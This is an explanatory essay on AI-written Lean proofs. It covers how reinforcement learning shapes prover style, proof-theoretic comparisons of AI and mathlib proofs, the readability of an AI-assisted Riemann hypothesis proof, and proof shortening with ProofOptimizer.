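| Commands led by an automation tactic | 25.5% | 32.9% | 22.2% |
| Tactics per command | 1.38 | 1.38 | 2.80 |

The change up to stage 4 fits the usual explanation. Commands led by automation became more common, and those that split a proof into cases or used induction rose from 2.1% to 7.3%. The trend reversed in stage 5. The share of commands led by automation fell below its starting level, and the share that introduce an intermediate claim or restructure the goal rose from 15.9% to 35.3%.

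The model still used the strong tactics but had moved many of them inside longer commands. Occurrences of `norm_num` rose from 23 to 48 per hundred commands, but each command also contained about twice as many tactics. Relative to all tactics, `norm_num` barely changed, `simp` rose slightly and `have` rose by more than a quarter, so the last stage added structure faster than it added automation.

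One theorem in the paper is that the sum of the cubes of the whole numbers below n equals the square of their sum. The stage-4 proof takes about 70 lines, many of which rewrite the same expressions, and starts a second induction partway through. The stage-5 proof takes about 20 lines and uses induction, inserts the known formula for the sum, splits into even and odd cases, and finishes with `grind`.

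Reaper-1 isn't a clean test of pass-or-fail training, because its search also applies a one-unit penalty for every command. This penalty encourages shorter proofs, but the model can also reduce it by packing more work into each command. Wang and colleagues found that calls to Lean fell by two thirds from stage 4 to stage 5, while the time Lean spent on them fell by only a quarter.

Evidence from a larger prover, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, is weaker. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) sorted its proofs by how evenly they divide the work among their parts. Balanced proofs made up 51% of the examples it was trained on before reinforcement learning and 56% of the proofs it wrote afterwards, a small shift and arguably an improvement. A more direct test would train two copies of one model on the same theorems, one with a pass-or-fail reward and one with an added reward for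 clarity, and have readers compare the proofs.

### Rewards for individual steps

Lean can report which tactic failed as well as whether the whole proof passed, so developers can reward individual steps. Kim and Yun tested this on the prover STP. If a proof passed, every tactic in it scored 1. If it failed, each tactic before the first error scored −0.05, and the faulty tactic and each one after it scored −0.1. After this training, STP solved 59.2% of miniF2F test problems within 64 attempts, compared with 56.7% before it and 57.9% with ordinary GRPO.

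The proof of the 1960 problem above came from this model. Kim and Yun contrast it with an attempt by the original STP, which tried `nlinarith` with less preparation and failed. The failed attempt also ended with nine copies of a command that looks for a matching assumption, all after the line meant to finish the proof. Extra preparation made one proof succeed, but Kim and Yun treat their examples as anecdotes. Average proof length stayed stable during training.

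Provers trained by reinforcement are scored on whether each step is valid, not on whether it is useful. In an attempt at a 2019 IMO problem about an unknown function f, the model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the given equation and then called `omega`, which failed because it can't reason about an arbitrary function. The nine substitutions were correct but did not advance the proof, and the method had no way to detect this. When a proof succeeds, its redundant steps also receive full credit.

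A time limit on checking may affect style more. Kim and Yun tried limits between 5 and 30 seconds per proof and found that 15 seconds worked best overall. They suggest that rejecting slow proofs pushes the model towards shorter ones, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) reports an attempt to reward style directly. Bonuses based on the number of tactics, intended to favour shorter proofs, slightly increased the number of problems solved. Bonuses for more powerful tactics and for steps that closed more goals each slightly reduced it. So pushing a prover further towards automation doesn't necessarily help it solve more problems. The developers treated powerful tactics as a sign of sophisticated reasoning, so a reward meant to improve quality can easily encourage the reliance on automation that readers complain about.

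### Other causes

Provers also learn to rely on automation without reinforcement learning. *Alchemy* (2024) reports that language models trained only to imitate existing proofs together proved 100 of the 244 theorems in miniF2F's test set. Their proofs averaged 1.38 lines, and most used tactics such as `norm_num`, `linarith`, `omega` and `simp`. This is strong evidence that the benchmark itself suits automation.

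Competition problems can also shape what provers are good at. Provers ranked differently on *FormalML* (2025), which tests the theory behind machine learning, than on miniF2F, a sign that some had overfitted to competition problems. The training theorems may matter too. *FormalMATH* (2025) examined 200 problems from Goedel-Prover's training set and found that 68% were algebra or applied mathematics, while discrete mathematics, number theory and precalculus together made up less than 5%. Algebra problems contain many equations and inequalities for automation to solve.

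Models may also fall back on strong tactics because they can't recall library results accurately. *FATE* (2025) had experts examine 39 attempts by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at hard algebra problems, all with correct mathematics but faulty Lean code. In 35 of them, the model had cited library results that don't exist or misused real ones. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't give an overall error rate, but the finding fits the toy calculation, in which strong tactics have an advantage because library steps are unreliable.

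Reaper-1 uses a separate program to look up relevant theorems. When Wang and colleagues replaced this program with one of Lean's built-in alternatives, Reaper-1 solved 165 test problems instead of 195. During training, the share of commands that cited a looked-up theorem rose from 6.4% to 19.5%, partly because commands became longer. Reinforcement learning can thus increase the use of the library when the model doesn't have to recall every theorem's name.

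These causes probably work together. The data and benchmarks make automation common, poor recall makes the alternatives risky, and reinforcement then strengthens whatever passes. The effect of the reward itself is clearest in the redundant steps, because it does not favor removing them.

### Provers in 2026

Some 2026 provers no longer train on pass or fail alone. NanoProof's reward favours proof trees with fewer levels. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026), which proves properties of programs, also rewards its prover for how well it divides a proof into lemmas. Lean must still accept the result.

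Other systems are agents that use a general-purpose language model and call Lean as a tool. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* lists several, including one built on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026) prints the instructions for one such prover, which is told to divide a problem into lemmas that are easy to prove and to make the final combination as trivial as possible. This may make proofs more readable, but its purpose is to help the prover find a proof. A mathematician wouldn't necessarily want to remember or reuse a lemma just because Lean's automation can prove it in one line.

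## How do AI-written proofs differ from human ones when measured?

Macbeth criticised a handful of machine-written proofs. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compares about 26,000 proofs by an OpenAI model with 143,000 from mathlib. The AI-written proofs contain many more intermediate claims that don't shorten the proof, and they more often repeat an argument instead of naming it once and reusing it. They are also longer, but mostly because of automation.

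### The proofs in the comparison

OpenAI's public library of AI-written mathematics has 524 projects and 26 million lines of Lean. That was too much to compile on Aryal's laptop, so Aryal used a random sample of 96 projects, with about 36,000 theorems. Three smaller collections came from other AI systems: Gauss's proof about sphere packing, AxiomProver's solutions to the 2025 Putnam competition, and Aristotle's solutions to the 2025 IMO.

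Mathlib is the main human reference. Aryal added two human research projects, one on the convergence of Fourier series (Carleson's theorem) and one on turning a sphere inside out. Like the AI projects, these projects aim at a particular result, whereas mathlib's contributors write for reuse.

Aryal measured the proof terms that Lean's kernel checks. A proof term is a tree in which each node is one step, so its size is its number of steps. To get the terms, Aryal compiled all the proofs against the version of mathlib that OpenAI's library uses. Many older proofs no longer compiled: 67% of the IMO theorems, 20% of those on sphere packing and 11% of the Putnam ones. Long proofs failed most often, so the smaller collections are skewed towards short ones.

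Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote the analysis code under Aryal's direction. Aryal checked the output against theorems that any correct measurement must satisfy. One check failed on more than half of the mathlib proofs it applied to, which led Aryal to find two bugs.

### How a named claim shortens a proof

Logicians call an intermediate claim a cut, and authors usually write one in Lean with `have`. For example, to prove that a ≤ c + 1 from a ≤ b and b ≤ c, an author might first prove a ≤ c, name it, and then use it.

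Copying a cut's argument to each place where the proof uses its claim removes the cut. Removing every cut gives the cut-free form, which proves the same theorem without naming any intermediate fact. Gerhard Gentzen showed in 1935 that every proof in standard logic has a cut-free form.

Suppose a proof needs the same 100-step argument in five places. Its cut-free form contains five copies, or 500 steps. With a named claim, the argument appears once and each use takes one step, for a total of about 105. (Aryal also counts one step for the naming, which makes 106.)

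In general, an argument of p steps used u times costs u × p steps when copied and p + u + 1 when named:

- A 100-step argument used once costs 100 steps without a name and 102 with one.
- A 2-step argument used twice costs 4 steps without a name and 5 with one.
- A claim that the proof never uses is pure waste.

In theory, reusing lemmas can shorten a proof enormously. The logician George Boolos gave an inference that takes a few pages to prove with lemmas, but its proof without lemmas (a cut-free proof) would not fit in the physical universe. Reuse saves far less in real proofs. In every collection, the claims that authors had named could halve the size of at most 2.3% of proofs.

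### What the numbers mean

These results cover proofs of at least ten steps:

| Collection | Number of proofs | Share with an intermediate claim | Share larger with their claims than without | Available compression realised | The same, for proofs that call no automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mathlib | 143,448 | 17% | 13% | 73% | 86% |
| Human research | 3,195 | 33% | 26% | 61% | 82% |
| OpenAI | 25,928 | 47% | 40% | 31% | 55% |
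| Sphere packing | 3,553 | 54% | 50% | 14% | 33% |
| Putnam | 353 | 73% | 67% | 30% | – |
| IMO | 29 | 69% | 55% | 33% | – |

Removing every named claim from each proof would shorten 40% of OpenAI's proofs and 13% of mathlib's. But Aryal's averages imply that OpenAI's proofs are only about 5% larger than they would be if they kept just the claims that save space, and mathlib's about 1% larger. Almost all of OpenAI's excess comes from claims used exactly once.

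Most of the gap arises because claims appear more often in proofs by OpenAI's model. Among proofs that contain a claim, about 85% of OpenAI's are larger with their claims than without, as are about three quarters of mathlib's.

The 31% is the share of the available compression that the proofs achieve by naming repeated arguments as claims, so a low figure indicates missed reuse. Suppose a proof's cut-free form has 1,000 steps. Naming every repeated argument worth naming would cut it to 500, but the author's own claims cut it only to 800. Aryal measures savings in bits, where one bit is a halving, so the available saving is 1 bit and the author's is log₂(1000/800) ≈ 0.32 bits, or 32% of the available saving. For a collection, Aryal adds up the bits over all proofs before dividing. The calculation ignores claims that don't shorten the proof, so useless claims don't lower the percentage.

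OpenAI's claims save slightly more per proof than mathlib's, 0.035 bits compared with 0.029. OpenAI's percentage is lower because its proofs contain about three times as much removable repetition, 0.115 bits per proof compared with 0.039. Naming every worthwhile repeat would shorten an average OpenAI proof by about 8%, while the model's own claims shorten it by a little over 2%.

### Which differences come from automation

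When a proof calls a tactic such as `omega`, the tactic writes a complete record of why its answer is right, called a certificate, into the proof term. Certificates are highly repetitive, and an author can't name a piece inside one. OpenAI's model calls automation in 21% of its proofs, compared with 4% in mathlib, so the 31% partly reflects which tools the model used.

That makes 55% against 86% the fairer comparison, because it covers only proofs that call no automation. The difference is still too large to be explained by chance. The human research projects are at 82% on this measure, and Aryal could no longer tell them apart from mathlib.

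Aryal tested each difference by pairing random OpenAI projects with random mathlib projects and measuring how often the OpenAI project had the higher value. If there were no difference, the OpenAI project would have the higher value 50% of the time.

| OpenAI's project has more ... | All proofs | No automation |
|---|---|---|
| steps per theorem | 87% | 73% |
| intermediate claims per 100 steps | 94% | 95% |
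| space wasted on claims that don't pay | 95% | 94% |
| compressibility | 63% | 55% |

Without automation, the surplus of claims is just as strong, but the difference in length shrinks, and the small difference in compressibility is no longer statistically significant. Aryal concludes from the change in length that OpenAI's proofs are longer mostly because they call more automation.

Compressibility here means how much the author's own claims could shorten a proof. It excludes repeated arguments that nobody named. OpenAI's proofs without automation still contain about 1.5 times as much total repetition as mathlib's, so they are "no more compressible" only in Aryal's narrower sense.

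Human researchers also write long proofs. The median number of steps per theorem is 29 in the human research projects, 27 in OpenAI's and 18.5 in mathlib. Human researchers also leave as many assumptions unused as OpenAI's model does. OpenAI's proofs differ from both human groups in having more surplus claims, with a median of 1.20 per 100 steps, compared with 0.64 in human research and 0.36 in mathlib.

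Buzzard (2026) expected AI tools to write Lean proofs ten times as long as an expert's. Aryal's medians can't test that estimate, because the collections contain proofs of different theorems.

Another early difference was no longer significant once the sample grew from 67 OpenAI projects to 94. In the first 67, reusing whole lemmas within a project had seemed to save more in the model's proofs than in mathlib.

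### The mix of steps

Aryal also compared the kinds of step the proofs use. To make steps from proofs of different theorems comparable, Aryal reduced each step to its general form. For example, every use of the rule "if a = b and b = c, then a = c" counts as the same kind of step, whatever a, b and c are. Aryal then profiled each project by how often it uses each of the 300 most common kinds.

The distance between two sets of profiles is also in bits, but here bits measure how different two distributions are, not savings. OpenAI's projects are 280 bits from mathlib's. Any two groups of projects differ somewhat, so Aryal also drew random groups of 96 mathlib projects as a baseline and found them 49 bits from the rest of mathlib. OpenAI's distance is 5.8 times that baseline.

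About a third of the distance between AI-written proofs and mathlib comes from certificates. When Aryal counted each call to automation as a single step, the distance fell to 182 bits, or 3.7 times the ordinary variation within mathlib. Two stricter versions of this count gave ratios of 3.4 and 3.9. For human research, the ratio fell from 1.8 to 1.1, which is within mathlib's own variation.

The distance measures how much the proofs differ, so a large one doesn't mean they are worse. For example, Mathlib recently switched from `omega` to a newer tactic, `lia`, that does the same job, and treating the two as different would have raised the distance from 280 to 316 bits. Subject matter could also explain some of the distance, since Aryal did not control for it here. Among the proof authors' own steps, the most distinctive pattern in OpenAI's proofs was a chain of inequalities, which may be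 more common in the subjects OpenAI's library covers.

### Counts from the source text

*Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) counted features of the Lean files themselves, which are closer to what people read, in four AI-generated libraries, mathlib and two other human-written libraries. The AI libraries have between 0.81 and 3.22 `have`-style claims per theorem, and the human ones between 0.21 and 0.64. Median proof length ranges from 22 to 49 words and symbols across the AI libraries, and from 10 to 17 across the human ones. Among the libraries that cover computer science, the human-written CSLib has 0.31 claims per theorem and the AI-generated CSLib Frontier has 1.61.

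So a different method, applied mostly to different AI systems, finds the same surplus of claims. But the one-off proofs that mathlib's volunteers archive outside the main library have 0.89 claims per theorem, which is within the AI range. People seem to write much as AI systems do when they only want to prove one result.

That explanation doesn't account for the differences in how the libraries share results. The AI libraries mark 14% to 37% of their declarations as private, which prevents other files from using them. In the human libraries and the archive, the figure is at most about 4%. The AI libraries also register far fewer "instances", which record that a structure belongs to a general class so that Lean can automatically apply results about the class to it.

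### The same theorems, proved twice

Comparing proofs of the same theorem rules out differences caused by subject matter. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, asked three language models to prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements* in ordinary language. Each proof could cite only the definitions, the axioms and earlier propositions.

About 40% of the citations in Claude Opus 4.6's proofs were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% in Thomas Heath's English edition of Euclid. The AI proofs were also longer, with average lengths ranging from 375 words for GPT-6 Astra to 702 for Claude Fable 5.1, compared with 314 for Heath's. Li and colleagues conclude that the models build arguments from the foundations where a person would cite an established result.

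To prove Proposition 18 of Book V, for example, Euclid argues by contradiction from three earlier theorems, while the model works directly from the definition of proportion. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established results barely changed its citations.

Opus cited more earlier theorems than Heath did, although they made up a smaller share of its citations. Heath's edition contains 1,889 citations, about 1,640 of them to earlier theorems. Opus made about 3,575 per run, about 2,145 of them to earlier theorems. It also cited nearly six times as many definitions and axioms as Heath. Some of the difference arises because Heath often leaves an axiom implicit, while the models had to list everything they used. About 68% of the Opus proofs followed the same path as Euclid's and differed only in how detailed their citations were.

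### Do these measures say anything about understanding?

Compression may matter. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compression is all you need* that human mathematics is compressible because it builds definitions and lemmas on top of one another. A reader needs to understand the proof of a named lemma only once, even if the lemma appears five times.

Aryal's measure covers only part of this, because it counts two arguments as repeats only if they are identical. Suppose a proof shows that 6 divides 5³ − 5 and 7³ − 7 by a separate calculation for each. Because the calculations differ, the measure may not count any missed reuse. A mathematician would prove once that 6 divides n³ − n for every integer n. Generalisations like this are much of what people value in a good proof, and Aryal notes that the measure misses them.

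The measure of wasted space has the opposite problem, since it can count helpful claims as waste. A claim used once makes a proof term larger, but it may help the reader see where the argument is going. In mathlib, 74% of intermediate claims are used exactly once. The inequality that Macbeth highlighted in her own proof would count as waste if the proof used it only once. But PreCFSG's *Quality, Elegance, Discipline*, a set of guidelines for AI-written proofs, lists "walls of have" among the symptoms of AI code. A surplus of claims is a warning sign, but someone still has to check whether the claims help.

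Readers also don't read the proof terms that Aryal's program measures. A call to `linarith` is one word in the file but may be hundreds of steps in the term, so the program can measure a proof as long even when its source text is short.

Mathlib is also a demanding standard, because its reviewers have proofs shortened and rewritten before accepting them. A gap between AI proofs and mathlib therefore partly reflects editing. The human research projects are a fairer comparison for unedited work, and the gaps are smaller there: 40% against 26% for proofs that their claims make larger, and 55% against 82% for realised compression without automation. But this evidence comes from only 11 compiled human projects from two research efforts.

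Results also vary with the task. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), which used another proof assistant, judged its agent's proofs generally maintainable and of high quality, though sometimes too wordy.

Measures of proofs also miss problems in the definitions around them. In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) had an AI agent formalise Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a result in algebraic geometry, and one of them then gave the code an expert review. The agent had introduced 62 definitions, and the review found only one of them well made. One useless definition only renamed the statement that a number is less than the dimension of a space. After two weeks of revisions based on the review, the proofs had fewer long runs of `have` statements, but the agent was no better at writing definitions. A prover's scores for proof structure could therefore improve while its definitions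 stay just as hard for others to build on.

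## Does it matter if nobody can read a verified proof?

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the zeta function, which is the sum 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + ... extended to complex numbers s. The function is zero at the negative even numbers, and the Riemann hypothesis is that every other zero lies on the line where the real part of s is 1/2. These zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

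On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released the proof that he and Claude had found, a Lean library of about 17.4 million lines in 175,187 files. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that only one of the files contains comments. The proof came with a four-page announcement but no paper explaining the argument.

### What the checkers confirmed

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on four grounds. The statement was already in mathlib, and experts in number theory and Lean had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the library without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof.

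Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran separate checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that an independently written kernel checked all 1,484,729 declarations on which the main theorems depend and found no errors.

For all of this, people only had to read the theorem's statement, not follow its proof. They could read the statement because it was short and used definitions from a library that experts had already read.

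### What mathematicians can learn from it so far

The website *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into 14 components and describes the argument in three stages:

1. A certain weighted sum over the primes up to x stays below roughly √x throughout some very long ranges of x, and such ranges exist arbitrarily far out.
2. A zero with real part above 1/2 would leave a trace in this sum that is too large for the bound, so there is no such zero.
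3. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so a zero with real part 0.3 would need a partner with real part 0.7. Stage 2 rules out the partner.

The first stage contains the one hard estimate, and the two later stages use well-understood techniques. Lean has also checked the later stages separately, with the estimate as an explicit assumption, so a number theorist can study them without opening most of the 175,187 files. This is good evidence that people can study an enormous proof piece by piece, although the hard piece is also the largest.

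Rubinstein wrote a guide to the proof with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. Its second version, dated 22 November, has 265 pages and reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a later account by Rubinstein, which explains the basic argument in 15 steps. One of the main ideas is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. In ordinary arithmetic, the only multiple of 1,000 strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 is 0. The proof uses a much more elaborate conflict between divisibility and size.

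On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley published a six-page note, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. According to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), it leaves out the computational detail to show the central mechanism. Root.cz lists two much longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, that try to reconstruct the proof in ordinary mathematical language. AI did much of the work on both long accounts, and nobody had yet reviewed either in full. So within two weeks mathematicians could learn the strategy, but those who wanted every detail had to rely on these accounts or on Lean code.

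Alpöge has acknowledged that the original code contains many unnecessary developments, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), and has said that a widely repeated figure of 250,000 pages for a written version was a joke. ITHome reports that volunteers tried to delete the code that the final theorems never use, but they could cut only about 8%, and their version never compiled.

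Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic did far better by rewriting the proof with Claude. On 25 November they published a compact version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and a more readable one of about 300,000. Sernau's method was to expand the definitions into one long, flat proof, look for simplifications and then pack the result up again. This exposed redundant steps that were spread across different files. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Both versions passed independent checks, but Sernau stressed that no mathematician had read the proof through. Claude wrote all the new code, so shortening the proof did not require a person to understand it.

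### From 49 pages to half a page

People played a larger part in improving the proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, no zero has a real part above some fixed number θ, which is less than 1. The standard estimate for the number of primes up to x is then off by at most about x^θ, ignoring slowly growing factors. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and the error in estimating that number is at most about 10¹² under the full hypothesis, where θ = 1/2, and about 10²¹ if θ = 7/8.

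OpenAI released a proof with θ = 7/8 on 6 October 2026, among 722 AI-written papers. According to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, the quasi-Riemann paper ran to 49 pages, and a few weeks later Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had summarised the argument in half a page. He had called OpenAI's papers on the subject horribly written and thought any mathematics journal would reject them at once.

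This report is second-hand, and a half-page summary may not be a complete proof. Radziwiłł was also an unusually well-prepared reader. According to kwnorton (2026), in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, techniques Radziwiłł had developed with Alexander Dunn contributed to the result. A summary that is enough for him might leave out most of what another number theorist needs. Still, if he could reduce the argument to half a page, the idea was much simpler than the paper made it look, and the paper was hard to follow mainly because of how it was written.

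Other changes weakened the result to make the proof clearer. OpenAI's second manuscript, which people had edited for readability, proves the weaker bound of 11/12. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ[i]* (2026) proves a still weaker bound, 599/600, in an attempt to make the proof shorter and more readable. That bound is useless for primes below 10²⁴, because the error it allows is larger than the number of primes, but any fixed bound below 1 is enough to prove the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

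*Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) instead makes the theorem stronger. It keeps OpenAI's formulas and uses the 7/8 result to prove a better bound, then uses that bound to prove a still better one. An AI coding agent helped with the search. The full Riemann hypothesis overtook all these bounds a few weeks later, but they show how quickly mathematicians can rework a badly written proof when it contains an idea they recognise.

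### What unread code costs a library

Formal proofs are most useful in a library, where later proofs can build on them, but somebody then has to maintain them. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise Maryna Viazovska's results on the densest way to pack spheres in higher dimensions. Another team already had a project to do this. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that this team found it better to throw the AI-generated code away and start again, still with plenty of help from AI, than to clean it up.

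Seven mathematicians experienced in formalisation wrote that essay, and they also expect little lasting value from Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Claude wrote its 13 million lines in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard, one of the seven, could not compile it until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Nobody seriously doubted either theorem, so confirming them added little. The potential gain was code that others could generalise and reuse, but the seven think neither project delivered it.

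Mathlib's standards give its reviewers similar grounds to reject code that Lean accepts. Reviewing also takes time. If a volunteer could properly review 500 lines an hour, the original proof of the Riemann hypothesis would take 34,800 hours, or about 17 years of full-time work. The compact version would take about four weeks, if the reviewer could read such dense code at the same speed.

Accepted code needs upkeep as Lean and mathlib change, and many of the older proofs in Aryal's comparison no longer compiled. AI can probably fix many such failures, which makes ugly proofs less of a burden. Poor definitions are harder to fix, because changing one can break every theorem that uses it.

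The mathematician David Bessis predicted that formalised mathematics would divide into an intelligible layer, like mathlib, and a layer he called "Mathslop", consisting of results known to be correct through proofs that no human has ever understood. He thinks the intuitions people gain while proving a theorem matter more than the proof, and that AI provers do nothing to supply them.

The two layers already exist to some extent, but the boundary between them is not fixed. Sernau made the Riemann proof more readable by rewriting it over five days, whereas the sphere-packing team found it easier to start again.

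One proposal is to put AI-written code in a separate library with lower standards, so that people can use it without adding to the work of mathlib's reviewers. Tau Ceti, a similar library, launched in July 2026. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, describes it as AI-authored mathematics that builds on mathlib, with humans in charge of the plans and AI systems doing adversarial review. It therefore has its own standards but does not depend on volunteers to read every line.

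But lower standards for definitions can weaken the certainty that Lean provides. The AI company Axiom recently used Tau Ceti to prove the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional entries on the list.

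He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable, because a definition that left out a real group would make the theorem false. But the proof would not reveal a definition that let in too much. The Riemann hypothesis did not have this problem, since its statement uses only mathlib's definitions.

### Proof as a proxy for understanding

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Three days later 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* in protest at the excitement over AI's results. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone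 Freaked Out*, they also warned that the industry's rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics.

In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford, one of the signatories, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's 166-page proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, thought the proof could help the field after serious rewriting.

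Solving famous problems used to be a good proxy for understanding, because a person could hardly prove a deep theorem without learning why it was true. In a March 2026 interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Tao explained that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to require new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. According to Rubinstein, Alpöge's proof makes such a connection, linking the distribution of primes to elliptic curves and theta functions. The proof seems to contain new mathematics, but people have to extract it.

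Tao also thinks a machine-generated proof can pass every check and still lack what he calls its "penumbra", the insight and understanding that surround a proof. People who work on a problem for months learn which approaches fail and why, and which steps matter. A good author uses this knowledge to decide what to emphasise. Even Alpöge had only part of this knowledge. According to MeteoWeb, Claude moved faster in the final stages than he could absorb, and he then had to catch up with its steps to teach them in seminars.

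At the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao divided mathematical work into five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting the community to digest it, and making it part of theory and teaching. According to Superinteressante's summary of the talk, AI and Lean speed up the first two stages but cannot complete the other three on their own.

### The value of certainty

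Knowing that a theorem is true can be useful even if nobody understands its proof. Many theorems in number theory assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalised version, and a verified proof of that assumption would make them unconditional. For example, a quick test can show that an odd number n is composite by using a series of smaller numbers. If the generalised hypothesis is true, every odd composite n fails the test for some number below 2(ln n)². A verified proof of the hypothesis would therefore guarantee that a hundred-digit odd number is prime if it passes the test for every number up to about 106,000, even if nobody knew why the hypothesis holds.

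Some mathematicians want the same certainty for their own research. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes using AI and Lean to verify results and explains how others can do so. Verification also helps people decide what to read. About 45% of OpenAI's 722 papers came with some Lean code. The company has retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had any. Avigad and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of unadorned formal proofs, concede that the check was important for Navier–Stokes, where it left little doubt about the solution even though the written proof was mostly incomprehensible.

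An argument written for people can have the opposite problem of being readable but unverified. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford released a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher there, which also aims to prove the generalised hypothesis. Vakil says humans wrote it without AI, and the mathematician Brian Conrad spent months examining it. Many experts were still reserving judgment because an earlier attempt by Masullo had failed. Lean users have begun to discuss how to formalise the manuscript.

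The medallists can accept all of this. They object to treating the checker's verdict as the goal, and the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* likewise describes proofs as valuable for both the certainty and the understanding they provide. The medallists would disagree with anyone who thought that understanding no longer mattered once a proof had been checked, but Alpöge does not think so. He called the release only one step and said he intended to understand the argument, simplify it and write it up properly.

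### Can AI explain its own proofs?

Unreadable proofs may be a temporary problem if AI can also explain them. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales asks an AI to explain the new ideas and overall picture of AI-written papers instead of reading them directly, then tries to fill in the details himself. Tao similarly used a chatbot to study the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Alpöge and Claude found in July. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof is more ambitious, with a specialist directing several models.

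AI-written proofs still vary in how readable they are. In August, Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine gave up on a paper by Claude after two hours. He could tell that there was something in it, but found it far too complicated. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, had to ask ChatGPT to rewrite a wordy argument as a conventional paper. Having to ask for a rewrite is a small inconvenience if the new version is good.

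Lean can confirm that a rewritten formal proof still establishes the theorem, but it cannot check whether a prose explanation describes that proof correctly. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found a mismatch between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. A mathematician who worked through the paper's 166 pages might therefore understand an argument that Lean never checked.

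## Is the shorter proof the better proof?

Length is the easiest quality of a proof to measure, so most attempts to improve machine-written proofs have started by shortening them. Deleting steps that do nothing is almost always an improvement. After that, a proof gets shorter mainly by citing more general lemmas or by leaving more of the work to strong tactics. Citing such lemmas usually helps a reader, but strong tactics often hide the argument.

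### How ProofOptimizer shortens a proof

Gu and colleagues released ProofOptimizer in October 2025. Its main component is a language model with 7 billion parameters that tries to shorten valid Lean proofs. Lean checks every attempt, so nobody has to supply examples of good simplifications. To create training data, the researchers split solutions to mathematics problems into 518,000 small theorems, discarded those that automation could prove immediately, and used Goedel-Prover-V2 to prove 145,000 of the rest.

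The system has four parts:

- A linter deletes tactics that change nothing. This alone cuts the average miniF2F proof from 334 tokens to 302, where a token is roughly one name, number or symbol.
- In expert iteration, the model writes four shorter versions of each training proof. If the shortest valid version is at most 80% as long as the original, the pair becomes a training example. The model trains on these examples and starts again from the shortened proofs, for three rounds.
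- In reinforcement learning, which replaces the third round in a separate version of the model, each attempt earns a reward for how much it shortens the proof.
- To shorten a new proof, the finished system writes 64 versions, keeps the shortest valid one and works on that next. After six rounds it does two more, with 1,024 versions each.

The reward is the relative shortening:

R = (old length − new length) / old length

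This applies if the new proof is valid and no longer than the old one. Otherwise R = 0. (The paper prints the formula with the sign reversed, which would punish every successful cut.)

The paper's most prominent example is a 1968 Putnam problem, which is to prove that 22/7 − π equals the integral of x⁴(1 − x)⁴/(1 + x²) from 0 to 1. ProofOptimizer shortened a proof from 1,097 tokens to 76 over several rounds. A model that did this in one attempt would earn a reward of (1,097 − 76)/1,097 ≈ 0.93.

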